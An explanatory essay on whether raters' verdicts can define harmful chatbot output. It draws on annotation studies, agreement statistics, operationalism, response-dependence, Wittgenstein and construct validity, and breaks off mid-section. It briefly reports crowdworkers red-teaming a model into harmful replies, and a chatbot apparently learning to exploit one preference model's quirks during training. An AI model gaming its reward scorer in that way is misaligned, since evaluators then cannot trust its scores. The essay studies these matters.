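# Can rater verdicts stand in for private experience in defining harmful AI output?

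## From a person's reaction to a harmfulness score

Companies and researchers test chatbots and image generators for harmful output, and the result is usually a number, such as the percentage of a model's replies that were harmful. To produce that number, people called raters or annotators, often working through crowdsourcing sites, read the replies and mark each one, or a program that imitates them does the marking. A rater verdict is one of these marks, such as "harmful", "not toxic", or 4 out of 5.

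Anyone can inspect a verdict, but words such as "offensive" and "distressing" seem to refer to what a person feels when reading a text, which nobody else can access directly. Distress, insult and satisfaction in this sense are private experiences. People disagree about whether harm is determined by the verdict, by the experience of those affected, or by consequences, whether or not anyone feels them. The verdict may also be only evidence of something further.

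### One reply, from reader to score

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot about failing a driving test for the third time, and the chatbot replies that some people are not bright enough to be trusted with a car. The user may feel humiliated, or laugh, or close the window and forget it. The evaluators will probably never find out, because the standard procedure starts with someone other than the user.

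The person who scores a reply for harm is a rater, who reads it as part of a batch. The rater may wince at it too, but that is the rater's private experience, not the user's. A user might read the reply hours after failing a test, while the rater may reach it as the fortieth item of a paid session. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-generated images, each rater worked through roughly 50 pairs of prompt and picture. To limit distress, the researchers hid each picture until the rater chose to view or skip it, so the people a picture would have upset most could skip it.

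Next the rater has to work out what the question means (harmful to whom? how badly?) and pick a point on a scale. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top, and raters used their own values to place prompts in between. They imagined that an assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer but read no actual replies, so any reaction they had was to an imagined text.

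A common rule for combining the raters' labels counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) applies this rule to 1.25 million news comments, most of which have four raters. A comment that badly upset one of its four raters and didn't bother the other three therefore gets the same non-toxic label as a comment that upset no one.

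A piece of notation shows what happens to the individual reaction at this step. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the model that survey researchers use, in which an answer is a true value plus an error:

Y = μ + ε

If a survey asks how many hours of television someone watched last week, the true value, μ, belongs to the person who answers. In machine learning, μ usually belongs to the reply being rated, which is assumed to have one true label that each rater's answer measures with some noise. Under that assumption, a rater's particular hurt can only be part of the error, ε. Chew and colleagues also build a version in which every rater has their own true label, but taking a majority vote assumes a single true label for each reply.

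The last step is to divide the number of replies labeled "harmful" by the total number of replies. If 60 of 1,000 replies are labeled harmful, the model scores 6 percent. Nobody can tell from that score how strongly any rater reacted, let alone what the user with the driving test felt.

### Felt, said and meant

People discussing a harmfulness score can easily confuse three questions: what the reader felt, what the rater said, and what "harmful" means, which is the standard for judging whether the rater's verdict is right. A user may feel humiliated by a reply that a rater passes as banter, and neither fact settles whether humiliation is enough for harm.

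Raters can also judge a message harmful when its recipient feels no harm. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, imagine a profane, hostile message in Chinese that reaches someone who reads no Chinese. A rater who knows the language would presumably flag it, but the recipient feels nothing. They would give the exchange a low toxicity score because they define toxicity as requiring both a perceived breach of norms and stress in the audience. They think existing text classifiers estimate only the breach.

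The word on the rating form also matters. Offence is the affront a person feels, or could be expected to feel, at an output. Harm is damage to someone's wellbeing or interests, whether or not they feel bad, as when a user follows confident but wrong advice about a medicine. Quality is how well an output does what the user wanted.

Ratings roughly support these distinctions. In *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) analysed some 120,000 ratings of short humorous texts. How funny raters found a text, which is one kind of quality, had only a weak negative correlation (−0.13) with how offensive they judged it to be in general. On harm and offence, Li and colleagues found that prompts touching on child harm, self-harm or crime received higher harmfulness ratings, while those touching on psychological and social harm received lower ones. Raters apparently think first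 of tangible danger when they see the word "harmful", so a harmfulness score may be a poor measure of hurt feelings.

The gap between raters' verdicts and their feelings seems to depend on how directly researchers ask about feeling. Meaney and colleagues asked raters whether a text targeted a group or would offend a large number of people, and separately whether they were hurt by it, either personally or on someone else's behalf. The answers correlated at 0.60, which is strong but still allows for many texts that people call offensive without being hurt. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found a closer match when they asked how offensive a post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". Those answers correlated at 0.86 overall and 0.70 for vulgar posts, and the researchers averaged them into a single offensiveness score.

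The texts and scales differ, so the two correlations are not strictly comparable. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that only Meaney and colleagues' second question calls for something close to a first-person report (a person's own statement of what they felt). Both of Sap and colleagues' questions are about the post.

### Two ways to instruct a rater

Designers of rating tasks can invite raters' own opinions or try to keep them out. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive, and its labels work like a very detailed survey of raters' views. In the second approach, called prescriptive, the designers write one rule and raters apply it, much as a moderator applies a platform's content policy.

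To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 annotators, in groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to disregard what other people might think. They gave the prescriptive group detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. This group was told to disregard any personal feelings about whether the post was hateful.

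Average agreement was 73.9 percent in the descriptive group and 93.7 percent in the prescriptive one. After a correction for lucky matches, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are 0.20 and 0.78. A control group got the prescriptive question with a short definition and no guidelines, and managed only 72.5 percent and 0.15. It was the detailed guidelines, then, that produced the agreement. (The posts were ones on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so a random sample would probably have looked less contentious.)

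The labels with high agreement come from raters who were told to set their feelings aside, so they don't record the raters' private experience. Experience can still influence these labels through the rule, if its writers consulted people whom such posts distress. The descriptive question doesn't quite capture private experience either, because someone can sincerely feel that a post is hateful and still be unmoved by it.

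Röttger and colleagues criticize datasets whose makers never chose between the two approaches, because the resulting labels neither survey opinion properly nor apply a single standard. They do not rank either approach above the other.

### Toxicity as a forecast

The best-known definition in this field comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which used comments from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles. It defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". The researchers' employer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, built a free scoring service called Perspective API on this definition. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and counts 61 papers that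 used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but the datasets still use the definition.

The wording has drifted. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) refers to language likely to make "someone" leave and, in describing the rating task, to a comment likely to make "people" leave. Raters asked about "you" forecast their own behaviour in a discussion they are not part of, while raters asked about "someone" or "people" forecast the behaviour of strangers and have to guess how many strangers count. Raters do not report a feeling under any of these wordings.

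Raters make this forecast with little information. For the news comments that Yue and Vance study, raters saw each comment without the one it answered, so they had to predict whether people would leave a conversation that the raters themselves could not see. There is also some evidence that people answer differently for others than for themselves. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" about every image. Ratings of harm to self were lower on average, with far more answers of "Not at all harmful". The ratings alone don't show whether raters were thinking of more vulnerable people and judged their reactions correctly, or overestimated how much strangers mind.

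Even a perfect prediction of who leaves would not reliably show who is upset. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and another in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger and deeper than others. Some readers seem to stay to argue or watch. Only one person can leave a conversation with a chatbot, and the user with the driving test may put up with the insult because they still want help with parallel parking.

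Hartmann and colleagues also found that the public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude and likely to drive users away, whereas under the instructions for raters either one was enough. A "toxic" label may therefore record a prediction that users will leave, or only a judgement about manners, and the label doesn't show which.

The task also doesn't fit neatly into either of Röttger and colleagues' categories. The definition leaves much to personal judgement, but before Goyal and colleagues' raters could start, they had to score at least 75 percent on a screening test. They received explanations of the items they got wrong, and the contractor picked the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups under study to avoid dictating answers to them. On everything else, the screening selected people whose opinions already largely matched the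 answer key.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

Researchers usually defend a set of labels by showing that the raters agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. In the notation above, Chew and colleagues define reliability as the proportion of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true score μ rather than from error.

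A construct is a property, such as harmfulness or pain, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from indicators. Its operationalization is the procedure they use to measure it, which here consists of the question, the scale and the voting rule. Construct validity is how far the resulting measurement reflects the construct. To establish it, researchers need theory and evidence from outside the procedure, and adding more raters of the same kind provides neither.

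The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 messages. The figures are invented.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rater A does not flag | 4 | 76 | 80 |
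| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 16 + 76 = 92 messages, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each flags a fifth of the messages. If they flagged messages at random at that rate, both would flag a message with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, which is very good by the standards of this field. Rastogi and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.24 for their images, though they deliberately picked images that had divided earlier raters.

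Now suppose that 20 of the 100 messages distressed the people who received them, and that only 8 of those 20 are among the 16 that both raters flagged. The joint verdict misses the other 12. If those 12 are all among the 76 that neither rater flagged, kappa between either rater and the recipients' distress is 0.25, against 0.75 between the raters. Each rater flags 20 percent of the messages, the same share that caused distress, so comparing the overall rates would not reveal that most of the messages each rater flagged did not distress their recipients.

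The raters may be right about every message if "harmful" means "breaks the rule in the guidelines". If it means "distresses the recipient", their labels are reliable but largely invalid. Discovering this would require asking the recipients, because the same two people could rate the messages again without revealing the problem.

High agreement between labellers can mislead even when raters' verdicts are the standard. Yue and Vance find that the share of news comments a crowd labels toxic falls by only 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread. They prove that a second labeller could match the crowd's labels with a kappa of 0.9, flag exactly as many comments, and still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where in the thread the few disagreements lie.

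## The view that raters' verdicts settle what is harmful

One view is that there is no gap between raters' verdicts and harm. On this view, a reply is harmful because suitable raters call it harmful, and there is no further fact for them to get right or wrong. If they accept the chatbot's remark about the driving test as banter, the remark was harmless, even though it humiliated the user.

Few people seem to defend this view openly, but evaluators can easily adopt it without meaning to, because they often have nothing to check the raters' labels against. Philosophers have also made arguments that could support it, though most of them were writing about length, colour or pain.

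### Letting crowdworkers decide

A clear example of this view in practice is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Crowdworkers talked to a model and tried to provoke it into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the crowdworker chose the more harmful one. The researchers said they did not aim to define "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the idea "as they see fit".

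They then trained a second program, called a preference model, to predict the crowdworkers' choices, and used its scores as rewards when training the chatbot. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models, so their verdicts helped both to train the chatbot and to evaluate it.

Bai and colleagues sensibly let raters decide what counted as harmful, because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They were also testing a training method, not a theory of harm, and they scored their models on separate tests of truthfulness and gender bias. A research team can rely on raters for this purpose without believing that they are always right.

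Anthropic soon changed its method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), keeping human verdicts on helpfulness but taking verdicts on harmlessness from a language model that worked from written principles. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses a model as the judge, with instructions to look for offensive or discriminatory content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters.

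Leading companies now publish long statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic uses one in training. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants and sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists harm minimization among five values. These documents leave less of the definition of harm to crowdworkers, but somebody has to judge whether a particular reply meets the standard, and it is still unclear what would make that judgement right.

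### Harm as the result of a procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, which made him wonder what a claim about pressure could mean when nobody could measure it. He answered in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length of a house is the number of times a measuring rod fits along it. Astronomers can't lay a rod between the earth and the moon, so they time a beam of light, and strictly speaking they are using a different concept of length.

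This view applies operationalism to chatbots by defining harmfulness as the result of asking chosen raters a set question about a reply and counting their answers by a set method. Nobody then has to speculate about hidden feelings. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens similarly held that, for scientific purposes, "to experience" is "to react discriminately", since other people can record reactions. A rater's click would be such a reaction.

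Bridgman's own views fit awkwardly with this position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes Bridgman's disagreements with psychologists who used his ideas to exclude private experience from science. Bridgman thought that only the person making a measurement could check and understand it, and he called these acts "as private as my toothache".

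Under the doctrine, two procedures also define two concepts, a drawback that Bridgman accepted. Röttger and colleagues' descriptive and prescriptive questions would then concern two different properties, and neither set of labels could be the better measure of hate. Changing the panel also changes the concept, so if a chatbot scores 6 percent with one panel in spring and 4 percent with another in autumn, a strict operationalist can't say it has become less harmful.

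The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's caution would leave science with endless separate concepts of length and temperature, and no simple account of how they fit together. In safety evaluation, the same caution would rule out the comparisons between models and between years that people want scores for.

Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures if the results matched, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. So two panels that gave the same verdicts on a shared set of replies could both keep using the word "harmful". But ratings don't reliably meet this condition. When Rastogi and colleagues asked people about harm to themselves and harm to others, the same people gave different answers about the same images.

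A further problem, which Chang credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies, is that a procedure that defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it. If a panel's verdicts defined harm, nobody could sensibly ask whether the panel was good at recognizing harm, yet researchers often ask questions like this. For example, Bai and colleagues split their data in two and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained chatbots to score well with one preference model and checked the results with the other. The two preference models' scores roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores.

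The researchers call this overfitting, which suggests that the chatbot was learning to exploit one scorer's quirks. A strict operationalist could not call it that, because each scorer would define its own version of "good reply", and the chatbot would simply be improving by one definition and not by the other.

Chang wants to keep a rule of caution from operationalism, that people should not apply a concept in a new domain without finding procedures that give it a meaning there. Chang doesn't defend operationalism as a theory of meaning, and Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

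His example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were hot enough to vaporize the mercury in a thermometer. Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and later converted his scale to Fahrenheit, which put his air-furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that some of the converted figures had to be wrong, because anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts once it glows bright red. Daniell relied on what people already knew about fuel, fire and melting, not on a better thermometer, so the word "temperature" had a meaning at these heats that didn't come from any single instrument.

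Researchers made something like Wedgwood's extension when they used a definition of toxicity written for online discussions to score chatbots. By Chang's rule, they would need to connect the two settings through other things people do, such as complaining about a reply, abandoning a conversation or following bad advice. Raters' verdicts would still help define "toxic", but evidence of those other kinds could be grounds for rejecting them, as Daniell's crucibles were for rejecting the clay readings.

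### Suitable people in suitable conditions

A more promising argument starts from concepts that do seem to depend on people's reactions. Food is disgusting because it disgusts people, and it would be odd to suggest that everybody might be wrong about it. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Antti Kauppinen gives a general formula for them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, which becomes, for offence:

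x is offensive if and only if suitable people S would have response R to x in conditions C.

The formula suits offence because offensive things have little in common except that people take offence at them. A slur, a joke at a funeral and a patronizing compliment, for example, share no vocabulary or grammar. Kauppinen quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz making the same point about immoral acts, which range from hoarding to vandalism and seem to share only people's disapproval.

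What counts as offensive then depends on what R stands for. If R means "judge it offensive", people's verdicts determine what is offensive, and a defender of verdicts has to choose this reading. R could also mean "feel offended", in which case experience determines what is offensive and a verdict is only a sign of that experience. Suppose that suitable people were all like veteran content moderators, who recognize a slur at once and no longer feel anything when they read it. The slur would be offensive on the first reading of R and inoffensive on the second.

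The philosopher Crispin Wright also puts judgement in the formula. One of his reasons is that the relevant feelings already involve concepts, so someone with no concept of the funny couldn't be amused. But David Lewis argued that if valuing something were just believing something about it, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. The same difficulty arises for unfavourable attitudes such as offence. If nobody had ever felt insulted, it's hard to see why anyone would object to an "offensive" remark. A defender of verdicts probably has to give feelings some background role, even if they don't decide individual cases.

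Even a perfect match between raters' verdicts and offensiveness would not show that the verdicts make outputs offensive. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and only those. Socrates asks whether the acts are pious because the gods love them, or whether the gods love them because they are already pious. Raters could likewise be making outputs offensive through their verdicts or detecting offensiveness that is already there.

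The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, by Ali Hossein Khani, sets out Wright's tests for telling the two kinds of quality apart. One test is whether we can describe the suitable judges and conditions without already assuming which things have the property. Red passes because we can describe them without knowing which objects are red. A suitable judge has normal eyesight, pays attention and looks at the object in good light, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day.

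Wright also considers the judgement that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive", which could have come from a rating form. A suitable judge would need to know Jones's motives and what Jones could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. The account fails because the judge would also need the right moral principles. To find people with those principles, someone must already know something about which remarks are insensitive, so the judges' verdicts can't be what makes a remark insensitive. If the right principles weren't required, an attentive and well-informed bigot would count as a suitable judge. Wright concludes that moral qualities don't depend on judgement in the way colours do.

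Rating projects face the same circularity when they screen their raters with a test, as Goyal and colleagues did. Somebody had to write the answer key before any raters had qualified, so those raters' verdicts can't be what made the key correct.

An evaluator could try to avoid the circularity by counting every ordinary adult as a suitable rater. This works for colour because ordinary people mostly agree about it, but they often disagree about what is offensive. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit point out that a response-dependent word may not pick out any property if observers don't agree.

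An invented example shows how much then depends on recruitment. Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of another judge a reply offensive. If a fraction a of the panel comes from the first group, the expected share of the panel that calls the reply offensive is

0.8a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.5a

The panel is expected to condemn the reply if more than 40 percent of its members come from the first group. A panel with 35 percent from that group would be expected to clear the reply by 52.5 percent to 47.5 percent, and one with 45 percent would be expected to condemn it by the same margin. Hiring more raters in the same proportions only makes each result more certain. The person who sets the recruitment quotas therefore decides, in effect, whether the reply is offensive, and needs a reason for the choice that doesn't come from the panel. One possible reason is that the people a remark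 targets have more authority to judge it, but that is already a claim about whose response matters.

Another problem is that the conditions needed for a good judgement can change what the observer is judging. Wright's account has to deal with a chameleon that is red in a dark room but sits on a green carpet. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but the chameleon turns green when the light comes on.

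Much the same can happen to the remark about the driving test. An evaluator who wants a careful verdict gives the remark to a calm, forewarned reader who hasn't just failed anything, and this removes much of what made it sting. Wright's solution for the chameleon is to move the conditions to the front of the formula:

If conditions C hold, then x is offensive if and only if S judges that x is offensive.

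The formula no longer gives the wrong answer about the chameleon in the dark, because it no longer applies in the dark. This is a large concession for chatbots, since verdicts would settle only what is offensive in the rating session, and people read almost all replies somewhere else. The evaluator could ask raters to imagine being the user, but a rater who does so is judging somebody else's situation and can get it wrong.

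The formula concerns what suitable people would judge in suitable conditions, but the four people who labelled a comment may also have been tired or rushed. So even if response-dependence is true of offence, their verdict is only evidence of what suitable people would judge in those conditions.

How widely the argument applies depends on which quality raters are asked to judge. Wright doesn't think that shape depends on judgement, because measuring the sides of a table that looks square can show that it isn't. Harm is often like shape. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a panel finds the reply harmless, the patient's blood test can show that the panel was wrong. Offence is closer to colour, since it is hard to name an instrument that could show everyone's reaction to be wrong. Quality can resemble either, because a computer can test whether a piece of code runs, but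 only readers can judge whether a limerick is funny.

### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains what looks like a more direct argument for ignoring private experience. In section 293 he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. People might all have different things in their boxes, things that keep changing, or nothing at all. If the word still has a use in their language, Wittgenstein says, it isn't the name of the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

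A defender of verdicts can apply Wittgenstein's beetle-in-a-box argument to the word "distress". People learned the word from one another without inspecting each other's feelings, and they use it successfully. The private feeling therefore seems irrelevant to what "distressing" means, leaving only public behaviour, including what raters say.

The private language argument, a little earlier in the book, seems to strengthen the case. In section 258 someone decides to write "S" in a diary every time a certain sensation occurs. The diarist can't define "S" for anybody else and can only concentrate on the sensation while writing the sign. When a later sensation seems to be the same one, the diarist has nothing to check this against, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here.

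In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Stewart Candlish and George Wrisley argue that the diarist never managed to give "S" a meaning, so there is nothing to remember correctly or incorrectly. They reject the view of many readers that the argument is about bad memory. That would make it a weak argument, since people also need memory to use public words. They admit that every interpretation of these passages is controversial, including their own. Hymers (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Private Language, Sensation and Perception*, denies that Wittgenstein was trying to refute the possibility of a private sensation-language, or to show that language is intrinsically social.

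Even if the argument works, the beetle example supports relying on verdicts less than it seems to. Wittgenstein concludes only that the sensation "drops out of consideration as irrelevant" if we think of "pain" as the name of a private object, as "beetle" was supposed to name the thing in the box, and he thinks that picture is wrong. In section 244 he suggests that a child who gets hurt first cries, and then learns from adults to say things that take the place of crying. On that account, a user who says "that was humiliating" is closer to wincing than to describing a private object.

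Wittgenstein does not deny that people have sensations. In section 304 an imagined critic accuses him of treating the sensation as nothing, and he answers that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He also agrees that pain behaviour with pain differs from pain behaviour without it, and asks what difference could be greater. So an evaluator can't cite him to justify ignoring a user's distress.

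Even if public criteria fix the meaning of "distress", a stranger's click in a rating task isn't obviously one of them, and nothing in the private language argument makes it one. Everyday criteria include tears, a sudden silence, and what a person later tells a friend, all of which concern the person who is distressed.

A rater's click can also be wrong in ways that other people can recognize. A rater who doesn't know the slang might mark "this beat is sick" as hostile, and a colleague who noticed would correct the label rather than conclude that the music review was hostile. *Philosophical Investigations* notes in section 269 that people's behaviour can show that they have misunderstood a word. Raters can also pretend, choosing "harmful" because they think the client wants strict labels. If the click were the criterion of harm, none of this would count as error or pretence.

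The diary example even works against the defender. If a panel's verdict settles what is harmful, then whatever seems right to the panel is right, which was the trouble with "S". Having many raters instead of one diarist doesn't help if every rater's answer is correct by definition. In section 265, Wittgenstein discusses a similar case, checking one memory against another, and compares it to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its news is true.

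Wittgenstein does think agreement matters. In section 242 he says that people can't communicate unless they agree to some extent in their judgements, and that what we call measuring depends partly on getting fairly constant results. If English speakers never agreed about which remarks were offensive, they would hardly have a concept of offensiveness. But when an imagined critic asks in section 241 whether human agreement decides what is true, Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not agreement in opinions. Even if a community needs broad agreement to have the word "offensive", a panel can still be mistaken about a particular remark.

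### A standard that others can repeat

The defender's best reply is to give up the theory of meaning and appeal to the purpose of evaluation. A buyer or regulator who wants to compare two chatbots needs a public, repeatable standard. Evaluators can publish the chatbots' replies, the question they put to raters, and the rules for recruiting raters and combining their answers. A rival team can then rerun the procedure and challenge the result. Nobody can rerun or check a past user's private humiliation in this way. On this argument, evaluators should use verdicts even if verdicts are an imperfect guide to harm, because evaluators cannot apply a standard based on private experience.

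A film has an adults-only rating because a board gave it one, and the rating is useful to parents who might have judged the film differently. Similarly, an evaluator could report that 6 percent of a chatbot's replies were "flagged by this panel in answer to this question". The raters' verdicts settle whether that report is true, without circularity. The procedure is repeatable only if a fresh panel recruited in the same way gives similar answers, which evaluators have to check.

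The difficulty comes when the evaluator shortens the label to "harmful". Suppose a company replaces its raters with more tolerant ones, and the share of replies labeled harmful falls from 6 percent to 4 percent although the chatbot hasn't changed. If the panel's verdicts settle what is harmful, fewer of the replies are now harmful. Most people would say the company had cheated. A defender of the view can forbid the swap by fixing the panel in advance, but then has to explain why the stricter panel was the right choice, and can't do so by citing that panel's own verdicts.

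## The view that a verdict measures something beyond itself

Anyone who thinks the company cheated by swapping in more tolerant raters treats harmfulness as something raters can misjudge. In social scientists' terms, harmfulness is a construct, like intelligence or anxiety, and a rater's verdict is fallible evidence of it.

### Tests without an answer key

An employer can check an aptitude test by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance, but an anxiety test is harder to check because no single behaviour is anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how psychologists should check a test when they have no fully adequate standard to compare it with.

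In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That could mean the test measures anxiety, or only academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of relations that a theory predicts a nomological network. Researchers can trust the test as a measure of anxiety if its results fit the network for anxiety better than the network for anything else.

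In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this thinking to software that scores people. They describe American health-care programs that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. Many of these programs choose patients with software that predicts future medical costs, on the assumption that needier patients cost more. But people with poor access to care have smaller bills than equally sick people with good access. In one system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Even software that predicted every bill perfectly could pick the wrong patients. Similarly, a program trained to imitate raters could predict all their verdicts and still miss much of the harm.

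### From a vague word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate chatbots face the same measurement problem as social scientists. They adapt a framework from political science to deal with it. Their main example is text that demeans social groups.

Researchers start with the background concept, which is everything people might mean when they call language about any group "demeaning". They narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. They might choose to study women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list patterns of language to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They also decide how to combine the patterns, for example by adding up the number of times each one occurs.

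In the next step, operationalization, they decide whether to recruit linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers, and they write guidelines with examples and counterexamples. In the final step, application, the annotators use the guidelines on a sample of the chatbot's replies to produce the measurements.

Separating these steps lets people see whether they are arguing about the definition or the procedure. Someone who complains that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational" is criticizing the definition, and needs no technical knowledge to do so. Technical knowledge is needed to find a bug in the program that adds up the counts, which is a problem with the procedure.

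Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the procedure. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, rely on crowdworkers but define a stereotype only in general terms, so each crowdworker had to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers interpreted "harmful" for themselves.

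Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tested a definition of "erasure" before anyone had built a procedure on it. Erasure is roughly speech that disempowers a group by denying or flattening what is distinctive about it, such as by denying that the group exists or has suffered. In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 participants gave their own examples of erasure, labelled sample statements, and then criticized the definition, which other researchers had written.

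Participants largely agreed with the definition but made some finer distinctions. They often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure. They saw an event "limited to women only" as only exclusion, until a second version told trans women to make their own spaces instead of "invading ours". They also wanted the definition to cover failures to credit a group for what it created, such as selling mahjong as a new invention.

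A score made up of verdicts on single replies could miss a harm that one participant described. The participants were discussing a chatbot that writes love stories about heterosexual couples unless users specify otherwise. One said it would be erasure if the chatbot was still making that assumption after 100 prompts, but a rater who reads only one of those stories has nothing to flag.

The participants leaned liberal and most were under 35, so a different group might have set different boundaries. Participants also tended to call the definition reasonable once they had seen it, so their approval is weaker evidence than their objections. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a rating procedure, so nobody knows yet whether the workshops would have produced better scores.

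### The error that more ratings leave behind

Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain two kinds of error. If someone measures a friend a hundred times with a good ruler, the small errors average out. Averaging doesn't help if the measurements are consistently wrong in one direction. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men by more, so collecting more profiles would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

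The same thing can happen with harm. Let H be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let J be 1 if the rater calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. The true share of harmful replies is E[H], and the score the evaluator should expect is E[J]. Each can be split into two parts:

E[J] = P(J=1, H=1) + P(J=1, H=0)

E[H] = P(J=1, H=1) + P(J=0, H=1)

Both contain the harmful replies that the rater catches, so these drop out when one line is subtracted from the other:

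E[J] − E[H] = P(J=1, H=0) − P(J=0, H=1)

The bias in the score is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses, both as shares of all replies. Suppose 80 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and raters catch 45 of them but also flag 15 harmless ones. Their score is 6 percent when the true rate is 8 percent, so the bias is 0.015 − 0.035 = −0.02.

Rating 100,000 replies instead of 1,000 would cut the random sampling error from about three-quarters of a percentage point to less than a tenth of one. The score would then settle more firmly on 6 percent. Adding raters to each reply can even make matters worse. If each rater has a 40 percent chance of recognizing a veiled insult, and they judge independently, a majority of three will recognize it 35 percent of the time and a majority of 25 only 15 percent of the time. (Chew and colleagues break the error down further, according to the cognitive, contextual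 and social influences on each label.)

Opposite errors can also cancel out. If the raters had wrongly flagged 35 harmless replies instead of 15, their score would have been exactly 8 percent, even though 70 of their verdicts were wrong.

On the view that verdicts settle what is harmful, a reply is harmful because the raters say so. H and J in the formula are then the same thing, so there can be no false alarms or misses, and the bias is zero by definition. On the measurement view, the bias could be any size, and researchers have to find out how large it is.

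The size of the measurement error also depends on how harm is defined. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, describes this error as the gap between a score and the systematized concept, which here is the chosen definition of harm.

### Four ways to check a harm score

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, of which content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity bear most directly on harm ratings.

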